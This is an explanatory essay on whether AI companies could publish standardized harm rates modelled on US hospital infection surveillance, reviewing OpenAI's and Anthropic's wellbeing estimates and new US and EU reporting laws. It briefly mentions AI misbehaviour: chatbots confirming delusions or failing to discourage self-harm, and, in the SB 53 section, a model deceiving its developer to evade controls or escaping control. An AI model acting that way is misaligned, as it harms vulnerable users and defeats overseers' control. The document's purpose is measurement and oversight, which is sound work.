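# Standardized reporting of AI harm rates across companies: lessons from hospital infection surveillance

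## The proposal and the hospital model behind it

Standardized harm-rate reporting is a proposal for overseeing companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) products. Each company would publish how often its products cause certain kinds of harm, relative to how much people use them. All companies would use the same written definitions so that outsiders could compare them. The proposal is modeled on US hospitals, which for about two decades have published similar figures for infections that patients acquire through their care. State laws came first, the federal Medicare program followed, and anyone can now look up an individual hospital's results.

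### Rates, incident reports and test scores

The numerator of a harm rate is the number of harmful events that meet a case definition, the written criteria for which events count. The denominator is the exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, such as the number of conversations or the miles driven by a self-driving car. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why the denominator matters. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but reporting or detection may also have improved, or twice as many people may be using the products. These possibilities call for quite different responses, and a count alone cannot distinguish between them.

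An incident report describes one event, which someone can then investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Such collections help people learn how things go wrong, but they are poorly suited to ranking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), warns that its counts do not estimate incidence or vendor risk. One research site supplies the largest block of its records. Vendors with mature disclosure programs appear more often than vendors without them, so a company could look worse because it disclosed more failures. A malware campaign gets one record regardless of how many victims it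 had.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they used the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 entries included three composite narratives, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single composite entry can represent many conversations, so the increase does not show that chatbots became five thousand times as dangerous in a year.

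Self-driving cars allow a more direct check, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to file collision reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 incidents from the news-based AI Incident Database with those reports, using statistical models to sort the years from 2014 to 2025 into phases of higher and lower risk. The paper's later abstract gives the agreement between the two sources as a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same news-based data did better than the models, identifying some shifts that the models missed. Still, the news-based data alone would have revealed very little about when risk rose and fell.

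A pre-release test score is the share of test prompts that produce a harmful answer before a model launches. It is a kind of rate, but testers choose the prompts that make up the denominator. A model that fails on 2% of test prompts might fail in a much higher or lower share of real conversations, depending on who uses it and for what.

### How an infection becomes a published number

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, runs the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), which sets the infection definitions and collects hospitals' reports. Its best-known measure concerns central lines. A central line is a catheter that ends in or near the heart, or in one of the great vessels, and that staff use to give fluids or drugs, draw blood or monitor circulation. CDC's *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026), a chapter of the NHSN manual, classifies a device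 as a central line by the position of its tip and how it is used, regardless of the type of device.

An infection counts as a central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI) only if a laboratory confirmed it from the patient's blood and it did not spread from another site in the body. The line must also have been in place for more than two consecutive calendar days, counting from its first use on an inpatient unit, and must still have been there on the day of the infection or the day before. The definition uses this timing rule instead of requiring proof that the line caused the infection. A catheter-associated urinary tract infection (CAUTI) is the counterpart for catheters that drain the bladder.

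Infection preventionists, the hospital staff who specialize in this work, have traditionally found cases by reading the records of every patient at risk and applying the criteria by hand. To measure exposure, someone separately records, at the same time each day, how many patients on the unit have at least one central line, so a patient with three lines counts once. The sum of these daily counts over the month is the number of central line-days. Larger units may count on one weekday each week and use the NHSN software to estimate the rest. A hospital that wants to take the count from its electronic records must first show that the electronic count stays within 5% of the manual count for three consecutive months.

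The rate follows by division:

CLABSI rate = (number of CLABSIs ÷ number of central line-days) × 1,000

A hospital with 6 CLABSIs in a year over 5,000 central line-days has a rate of 1.2 per 1,000 line-days. *National healthcare-associated infections surveillance programs*, a review of several countries' systems, gives the CAUTI rate in the same form, with urinary catheter-days as the denominator.

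A raw rate would be unfair to hospitals with sicker patients, so CDC also calculates a standardized infection ratio (SIR), the number of infections observed divided by the number predicted. CDC makes the prediction using statistical models fitted to national data for a baseline year. If the models predict 4 infections for the hospital that had 6, its SIR is 1.5. CDC gives no SIR when the prediction is below 1, because the ratio would be too imprecise to use.

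Hospitals submit their numbers monthly. CDC's *Operational Guidance for Acute Care Hospitals to Report Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection* (2025) sets a final deadline four and a half months after the end of each quarter, and the public figures don't include changes made after that date. A unit with no infections must report "no events" so that missing data isn't mistaken for zero infections. CDC then sends each hospital's SIR to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people.

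CMS penalizes hospitals financially in two main ways. Hospitals that fail to submit the required quality data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, whatever their results, under CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). The second penalty depends on results. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* combines five infection measures, including CLABSI and CAUTI, with a composite of other complications, and cuts Medicare payments by 1% for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. Hospitals get 30 days to review their scores privately before publication, when they can dispute the calculations but cannot revise the number of infections or line-days. CMS then posts the results in a public data catalog, as it did in March 2026 according to Quality Reporting Center's *FY 2026 Hospital Pay-For-Performance Program Results Now Available* (2026).

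### From confidential surveillance to Medicare penalties

CDC started its first national system for hospital infection surveillance in 1970 with 62 hospitals, according to *Healthcare-associated infections and conditions in the era of digital measurement* (Classen, Rhee and colleagues, 2024). Hospitals joined voluntarily and CDC kept their results confidential, so the system did not begin as a tool for public comparison. The people who ran it considered both features critical to its success, along with standard definitions and risk-adjusted rates (Gaynes, Richards and colleagues, 2001, *Feeding back surveillance data to prevent hospital-acquired infections*). On its archived page about the system, *National Nosocomial Infections Surveillance System (NNIS)*, CDC treated the data as reliable on the assumption that infection staff had "no incentives to over- or underestimate their results".

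That assumption no longer held once infection rates were made public and tied to payment. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* drew wide attention to preventable harm in hospitals, and state legislatures began to require public infection reports. Classen and colleagues date the first mandates to 2002, but the earliest law listed in Consumer Reports' *Summary of State Laws on Hospital-Acquired Infections* (2008) is one Illinois passed in 2003. By October 2008, 25 states required public reporting of infection rates, two more required confidential reports to a state agency, and one allowed voluntary publication.

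The laws varied widely, and some barely worked. Florida published the first hospital-by-hospital report in November 2005, but based it on billing records that many hospitals called too inaccurate for the purpose. According to Consumer Reports, the agency responsible for Illinois's law failed to carry it out. In New Hampshire, the sponsors asked for $138,000 for the program and the legislature budgeted $1. New York was more careful. Its hospital associations and consumer groups jointly backed the bill, and the law made the first year of data a pilot that named no hospitals.

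The states also needed a common way to measure infections. CDC opened NHSN, the successor to its 1970 system, to a limited number of facilities in 2005 and to hospitals nationally in 2007, according to CDC's *National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN)*. CDC kept participation voluntary, but a growing number of states required it by law. Pennsylvania, which had been publishing infection data collected by its own methods, switched to NHSN in 2007.

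Medicare made a similar correction. In 2008 it stopped paying hospitals for the extra care required by certain preventable conditions, including several infections. It identified these conditions from billing codes, which miss many true infections, so it moved to NHSN definitions, beginning with CLABSI. Federal reporting started in intensive care units in January 2011, extended to general medical and surgical wards in 2015, and reached oncology units in January 2026. The 1% penalty took effect on October 1, 2014 (CMS, 2025). NHSN has grown from 300 hospitals in 2006 to more than 38,000 healthcare facilities of all kinds today.

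CDC had been collecting infection reports for four decades when Medicare began to require the data, and for most of that time the people reporting had little reason to distort them. This chronology shows how long the preparation took, but not whether it reduced infections. CDC estimates that about 18,100 CLABSIs still occur each year in US acute care hospitals, after a 10% fall between 2023 and 2024.

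### Where the AI proposal came from

*Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023, is the clearest early version of the AI proposal. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called on companies to report how they define and detect each category of harmful output, how often it occurred in the reporting period, and what they do to prevent it and how well that works. Where the harm violated the terms of service, companies would also describe their enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that companies could do this cheaply by analyzing a small sample of conversations, using software to find likely cases and people to judge them. They also argued that AI harms depend at least as much on how people use a model as on the model itself, and that laboratory testing cannot reveal how people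 use it. They cited as precedent the figures social media companies already publish on the spread of harmful content, and did not mention hospitals.

A second group of proposals concerns adverse-event reporting, in which companies and users report individual failures to a central body. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, cites healthcare and transportation as the sectors with long experience of it. The Federation of American Scientists has hosted a plan for a voluntary national hub modeled on existing systems for aviation, cybersecurity, and food and drugs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also draws on aviation and vehicle safety, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring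 of AI* (2024) cites healthcare but adds that incident reporting there works best when it connects to standardized corrective action. These proposals mainly aim to collect reports of events so that others can learn from them, and a hub could do that well without showing which company's product is safer.

Rates of AI harm became a focus in 2026, when several researchers turned to epidemiology. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) had already contrasted incident databases, which record harms after the fact, with measurement across a whole population of users. Mengesha and colleagues come closer to a usable method. They take from epidemiology the standardized case definition and the separation of exposure from harm, and build every question on one template: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur in this period? For chatbots and self-harm, the population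 is conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is a reply that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. The resulting rate resembles infections per 1,000 line-days because its denominator includes only occasions when the harm could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues name healthcare as a precedent, along with aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. Abraham and colleagues draw on epidemic surveillance, which aims to judge whether a problem is growing or receding in society as a whole, and neither group sets out to rank companies.

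So the comparison with hospital infections is looser in this literature than one might expect, but hospital reporting is still the closest precedent for what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. It is closer than social media in one respect, because named institutions report a defined harm, over a known exposure, on a form designed by an outside body. Self-driving cars are the only AI product already near this standard. Santoro points out that regulators can compute their crashes per million miles and compare companies.

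### What the argument needs to be true

The case for extending such reporting to AI in general rests on six premises.

1. Harms can be defined. Reviewers at different companies must be able to read the same criteria and the same conversation and reach the same verdict.
2. Exposure can be counted. Santoro shows how open this is in medicine, where the denominator might be every output of a model, every decision a clinician makes with its help, or every patient encounter in which it is running. Each gives a different rate for the same set of harms.
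3. Cases can be found. A company that looks less hard will report less harm, and a low rate then reflects weak detection.
4. Companies can be fairly compared. A companion app for lonely teenagers and a coding assistant serve different people, and the figures must allow for that. The numbers must also be large enough. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that severe crashes are so rare that showing a safety difference between automated driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles.
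5. Reports can be trusted. Hospitals give grounds for caution here: in CDC and CMS's *Adherence to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC's) Infection Definitions*, the two agencies responded to anecdotal reports that some hospitals were deliberately leaving infections out, while saying they had no evidence of a widespread problem.
6. Publication makes products safer. Accurate figures that change nobody's behavior would be an expensive form of bookkeeping.

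Hospitals have had to deal with all six premises, which depend on one another. A perfect count of conversations doesn't help if nobody can agree on what a case is, and if companies can lower their case counts without anyone noticing, publishing the rates may reward the wrong companies.

### Where hospitals and AI companies differ

NHSN surveillance relies on trained staff who watch patients in the hospital. It covers inpatient units where someone can count the line-days. CDC does not require hospitals to look for CLABSIs after discharge, and an infection that begins later than the day after a patient leaves does not count against the unit. Most AI users have no trained staff watching them. The company sees their conversations but little of what happens afterward. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot does so at home, and the victim of an AI-written fraud may never have used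 the product.

An AI company does, however, have a word-for-word record of each conversation, while a hospital has no comparably complete record of a patient's day. For harms in the text itself, such as a defamatory claim about a living person, AI companies may therefore have better records than hospitals. They don't have these records when people run open models on their own devices. Narayanan and Kapoor thought reporting was infeasible in that case and would instead require it of cloud services that host such models. Hospitals can also base the definition of a bloodstream infection on a blood culture, but there is no obvious equivalent for manipulative or careless advice.

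The other large difference is the pace of change. NHSN has used three baselines since it began, from 2006–2008, 2015 and 2022. It can keep each one for years because central lines change little from year to year. Hospital figures for January to March are not due until August 15. AI companies change their products within weeks, sometimes without changing the name, so a rate reported on the hospital timetable could easily describe a model that is no longer available. A faster timetable would leave fewer events in each period, and the rates for rare harms would then fluctuate by chance.

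There are also far fewer AI developers than hospitals. A national baseline built from thousands of hospitals barely changes when one of them improves, but with only a handful of large AI developers, the biggest would largely determine the baseline. Medicare can make hospitals report because it pays them. No single customer has that much power over the AI companies, so a reporting scheme would need a legal mandate or the companies' consent.

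## What AI companies publish and must report now

Voluntary and legally required reporting both already exist in part. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish estimates of how often certain worrying things happen in real conversations. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to report some kinds of events. The voluntary figures are more like hospital infection rates than most of the mandatory ones are, but nobody can use them to compare the two companies.

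### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems in a given week and what share of all messages contain such signs. It also estimates how much a recent update reduced bad replies in each area.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in substandard replies |
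|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign. The suicide row also mixes two case definitions. The user figure includes only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

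These small percentages represent many people. Raicu noted that week in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. At that figure, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

The first two columns describe users and reveal little about ChatGPT's conduct. Someone in crisis who gets a good answer counts the same as someone whom the chatbot pushes further into a delusion. These OpenAI estimates resemble a count of hospital patients with a central line, who are at risk of infection, rather than a count of those infected. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot may cause some of the distress itself, and the estimates do not separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already unwell when they opened it.

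To report a harm rate, OpenAI would also have to publish how often ChatGPT answered these people badly. The last column comes close, because it covers replies in real traffic that did not fully meet OpenAI's own written standards. But OpenAI published only how much the rate of these replies changed, not the rate itself. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

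OpenAI published absolute scores for its internal tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated grader found that the new version of GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The score rose from 27% to 92% on other mental health conversations, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The size of the improvement does not carry over either. Failures on the other mental health conversations fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% drop in real conversations.

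Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not which users were in crisis, so their review is not evidence for the prevalence estimates. OpenAI published no comparable agreement figure for the users it flagged.

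That gap matters because the signs are so rare. OpenAI says its system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless message in every 10,000, false alarms alone would account for the whole 0.01% in the psychosis row.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with these. Hospital infection rates are also hard to compare across years when CDC revises a definition. But CDC revises it for every hospital at once, so hospitals can still be compared with each other.

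### A snapshot or a series

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, responded in *The New York Times* the next day. Altman had said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would soon allow adult content, and Adler wanted to see the evidence. In *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, Tangermann quotes Adler calling the disclosure a "great first step" but objecting that it came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Without those earlier rates, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

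This criticism is stronger for the prevalence figures than for the replies, because OpenAI compared the new model's replies with those of the version it had released in August. But OpenAI chose the baseline, wrote the standard and decided when to publish. Raicu quotes an earlier post in which Adler warned that companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", and notes that OpenAI advertised the 65% to 80% improvement in the subtitle of its announcement. Hospitals, by contrast, report their infection numbers every month, whether or not the numbers reflect well on them.

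Georgetown Law (2025) criticized OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, not explaining why it had left out problems such as substance abuse, and not committing to regular updates. The critique asks for consistent criteria and repeated measurements so that the public can judge whether harms are declining.

OpenAI's regular reports cover other subjects and include no mental health rates. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly counts of government requests for user data (620 for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026) and of the child-abuse reports that the company files. A February 2026 post, *Update on mental health related work*, describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

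OpenAI released its first report on teenagers in October 2026. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its safeguards work, but some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, and the reminder's effect can't be isolated without a comparison group. The time teenagers spend with a chatbot is also very weak evidence of what it tells them.

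### Anthropic's estimates of "disempowerment potential"

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a different kind of estimate in January 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an AI assistant undermines a person's ability to think and act for themselves, based on 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations with the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025.

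Their definition has three parts. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what they did afterward. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated each of the three on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

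- Reality distortion potential is severe when the AI confirms a delusional belief, such as a government plot against the user, or provides fabricated information.
- Value judgment distortion potential is severe when the user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential is severe when the user hands over many decisions and actions across different areas of life.

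A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total, against the written criteria.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary reports severe value judgment distortion potential in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion potential in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. The researchers also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, and found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

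Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound because people do not always notice such harm, and those who do may not return to the chat to mention it.

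For reality distortion, this measure is closer to a harm rate than anything OpenAI published, because a conversation counts only if Claude did something wrong. For values and actions, the severe criteria mostly describe what the user does. A user who asks an assistant to settle every moral question would raise the rate, though a better assistant might have turned some of those questions back to them.

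In a modest validation, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales (the three kinds of potential and four conditions that might amplify them), which gave 350 ratings to compare with the model's. The model matched the human exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one, and moderate cases are much more common. For action distortion potential, Anthropic's chart puts moderate cases at about 1 in 113 conversations and severe ones at about 1 in 6,000. If the model mistakenly rated just 2% of the moderate cases as severe, the severe rate would roughly double.

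The first filter also loses cases. When the researchers ran both stages on 5,000 conversations, the filter had discarded about 12% of those the full process rated moderate or severe for some kind of disempowerment potential. But these conversations came from users who had shared their chats with Anthropic by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The filter discarded 78% of them, against 93% of the main sample, so the two samples differ, and the true loss in ordinary traffic could be higher or lower.

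The one trend Anthropic reported comes from the same kind of feedback data. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic says it cannot tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different people may have started giving feedback. Users may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as models improved, which would make other problems a larger share of the feedback. So even a company with one set of criteria and full access to its own data could not tell whether its product was becoming more harmful.

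### Why the two sets of figures cannot be compared

OpenAI found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and Anthropic found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, one per user and the other per conversation. A reader who saw them side by side might well conclude that ChatGPT and Claude have the same problem to the same degree.

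OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures count different things. OpenAI's figure includes someone in a manic episode who gets a careful, sensible reply, but Anthropic's would not. A healthy person to whom the chatbot gives fabricated information would count only in Anthropic's. In principle, a company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The denominators differ too. OpenAI counted weekly users and messages, and Anthropic counted conversations. The choice of unit affects the rate substantially, since OpenAI's psychosis figure is seven times as high per user as per message. Converting one company's figures to the other's unit would require knowing how many conversations each user has and how flagged conversations are distributed among users, and neither disclosure includes this.

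A company's harm rate also depends on who uses its product and for what. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, while OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. About 40% of the Claude conversations involve software development, and fewer than 1% of those have moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If half the programmers stopped using Claude, its overall rate would rise even if its behavior stayed the same.

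Better documentation would not be enough to compare the two companies, because someone would still have to apply the same criteria and the same detector to conversations from both. Transluce, an independent evaluator, came closest in August 2026, when it generated more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people seek mental health support from their chatbots. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly in less clear cases, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide.

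That is a fair way to compare models, but it does not measure how often any of them causes harm in use. Results also depend heavily on the test's setup. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk of suicide or self-harm. The figure was 86% in longer simulated conversations, and 91% when the model had to take over a real conversation that an older Claude model had begun, sometimes badly.

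### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, comes closer than any other law to requiring regular, public reporting by AI companies on a particular danger. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. That wording may well cover some general-purpose assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include showing users who express such thoughts a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline.

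From July 1, 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notifications it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office then posts the data online. SB 243 therefore requires a public count on a fixed schedule, even when the number reflects badly on the company. In these respects it improves on anything the companies have published voluntarily.

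A crisis referral is something a company does to protect a user, so publishing the number of referrals is like publishing the number of blood cultures that a hospital's doctors ordered. A higher count may mean that more users are in distress, that the product has more users, or that the company is better at noticing distress. Suppose two companies each host a million conversations in which someone expresses suicidal thoughts. One company's detector catches 90% of them and the other's catches 30%, so the first reports 900,000 referrals and the second reports 300,000. If the count is read as a measure of harm, the second company looks three times as safe, even though it left 700,000 conversations without a referral. A high count isn't a reliable sign of good protection either, because the first company might have had three times as many users.

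A denominator would adjust for the number of users, but SB 243 limits the report to the items it lists, which do not include the size of the user base. A denominator also would not correct for differences in how companies detect suicidal ideation. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring it but does not prescribe one. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* reports that companies currently use a range of approaches and that no assessment of this kind predicts real-world suicide well.

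Anthropic's system shows how a design choice could affect the number of referrals a company reports. A classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. Including fiction is probably sensible, since people sometimes describe their own troubles as fiction. But a company that counted every such banner would report more referrals than a competitor that ignored fiction, even if both served the same people.

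Detection can also fail without anyone outside noticing. ChatGPT's version for teenagers is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no alerts arrived. OpenAI disputes the tests, telling Reuters that linking the accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have ended too early. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the assessment, replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that notifications came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. SB 243 counts a different kind of notification, but those could also fail unnoticed. Youth AI Safety Institute's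 *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* asks for data on how often the system fails to send an alert when it should, which would settle the dispute.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms above a certain size to regularly publish similar counts for content moderation, including how many notices of illegal content they received and how many restrictions they imposed. They must also report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and, separately, their average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI lists reports under this law for 2024 and 2025. Anyone could in principle divide the counts by the number of users, but this would give a rate of moderation rather than harm, since a platform that removes more may have more bad content or stricter moderators.

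### Laws that require notice of serious incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works differently. It applies to developers of the most computationally expensive AI models and requires them to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The term covers four kinds of event:

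- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk here is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would ordinarily not be covered.

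Each notice under SB 53 describes a single event. The public does not see the notices, which the law exempts from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary, but it must anonymize and aggregate the information. Doing so protects trade secrets and encourages candor, much as CDC's confidential system once did for hospitals, but it also prevents anyone from using the summary to compare developers.

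New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to notify the state once they determine that a safety incident has occurred. Here too, the state receives individual notices, and the public gets an annual report from a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The US federal government began its own incident process in October 2026.

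In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and two for the most widespread incidents. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but a separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

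The 15-day deadline in Article 73 depends on a judgment about cause. A company must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The company makes the first assessment itself, even when its product may have caused a death. Hospitals don't have to make this judgment for bloodstream infections, because CDC uses a timing rule.

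## Deciding what counts as a case

A timing rule determines only whether an infection is attributed to a central line. To get comparable counts from thousands of hospitals, CDC also has to answer every other question about a case in writing, so that any two reviewers would classify the same patient the same way. AI companies would have to write similar rules for judging conversations instead of blood cultures.

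### The definition of a CLABSI, step by step

The bloodstream infection chapter of CDC's manual runs to more than 40 pages. A reviewer can start by checking that the line has been in place for more than two days. If staff remove one line and insert another, the count of days continues unless a full calendar day passes without a line, in which case it restarts at one. When a patient has several lines, the reviewer does not have to work out which one caused the infection, because CDC wants to measure the risk of using such devices in general.

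CDC's *National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) Patient Safety Component Manual* (2025) also sets timing rules for most infections. Everything needed to meet the criteria must occur within a seven-day window, from three days before the positive test to three days after it. The date of the infection is the date of the first sign in that window. If that date is no later than the day after admission (day 2), the infection counts as present on admission. From day 3 onward, it is attributed to the hospital. Small differences in timing can therefore decide a case. In one of the manual's examples, a patient has a fever on day 2 and a positive urine culture on day 4, so the infection counts as present on admission. If the fever starts on day 5 instead, the same infection is attributed to the hospital. For 14 days, further positive cultures of the same type are added to the existing case instead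 of being counted as new ones.

The criteria also depend on the organism. For a recognized pathogen such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, one positive blood specimen is enough, even if the patient has no symptoms. CDC is stricter about common commensals, bacteria that normally live on the body and often contaminate samples. These count only if they are found in two separate blood draws on the same or consecutive days, and an adult patient must also have chills, low blood pressure or a fever above 38.0°C. A few organisms, including *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, never count toward a CLABSI.

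Finally, the reviewer rules out infections that began elsewhere in the body. For example, an infection counts as coming from the lungs only if the patient meets CDC's separate written definition of pneumonia and the blood culture either matches an organism from the lungs or is itself part of the evidence for pneumonia. Otherwise, the reviewer attributes the infection to the line by default, even if a doctor believes the bacteria came from the lungs. CDC also exempts some special cases, such as patients on certain heart pumps and patients who staff saw or suspected were injecting something into their own line. The notes must specifically mention injection, so biting or picking at the line does not qualify.

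Some clauses like that one probably began with an argument over a real patient, since CDC revises the manual every year partly in response to users' feedback. The changes for January 2026 include additional organisms that can never count and a longer window for bone infections (CDC, 2026).

### Why the definition differs from a diagnosis

Gaynes and colleagues wrote in 2001 that surveillance definitions "do not define clinical illness" and exist so that institutions can apply them consistently. A doctor diagnosing one patient can weigh any evidence that helps, but for surveillance, CDC accepts a physician's diagnosis as evidence only for ear infections and upper respiratory infections. For all other infections, hospitals must use "these standardized criteria, and only these criteria", a rule quoted in *Team-based infection preventionist review improves inter-rater reliability in identification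 of healthcare-associated infections*.

This sacrifices some accuracy. *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections* describes a permanent trade-off between capturing true infections and measuring them in a way that other institutions can reproduce. According to *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* (2022), doctors' own diagnosis of an infection caused by a catheter depends partly on whether staff removed the catheter and sent its tip to the laboratory. Hospitals differ in how often they do that, so a comparison based on the clinical diagnosis would partly reflect their testing practices.

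*A comparison of National Healthcare Safety Network surveillance definitions to physician review* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2023) examined 147 bloodstream infections in patients with eligible central lines at one 400-bed hospital. It compared the official NHSN classification with the judgment of infectious disease physicians who had read the full records. The physicians attributed 70 infections to the line, while 63 met the NHSN definition. The totals are close because the definition's errors partly offset each other. It missed 20 of the physicians' 70 cases, and 13 of the 63 it included had, in the physicians' view, started somewhere else.

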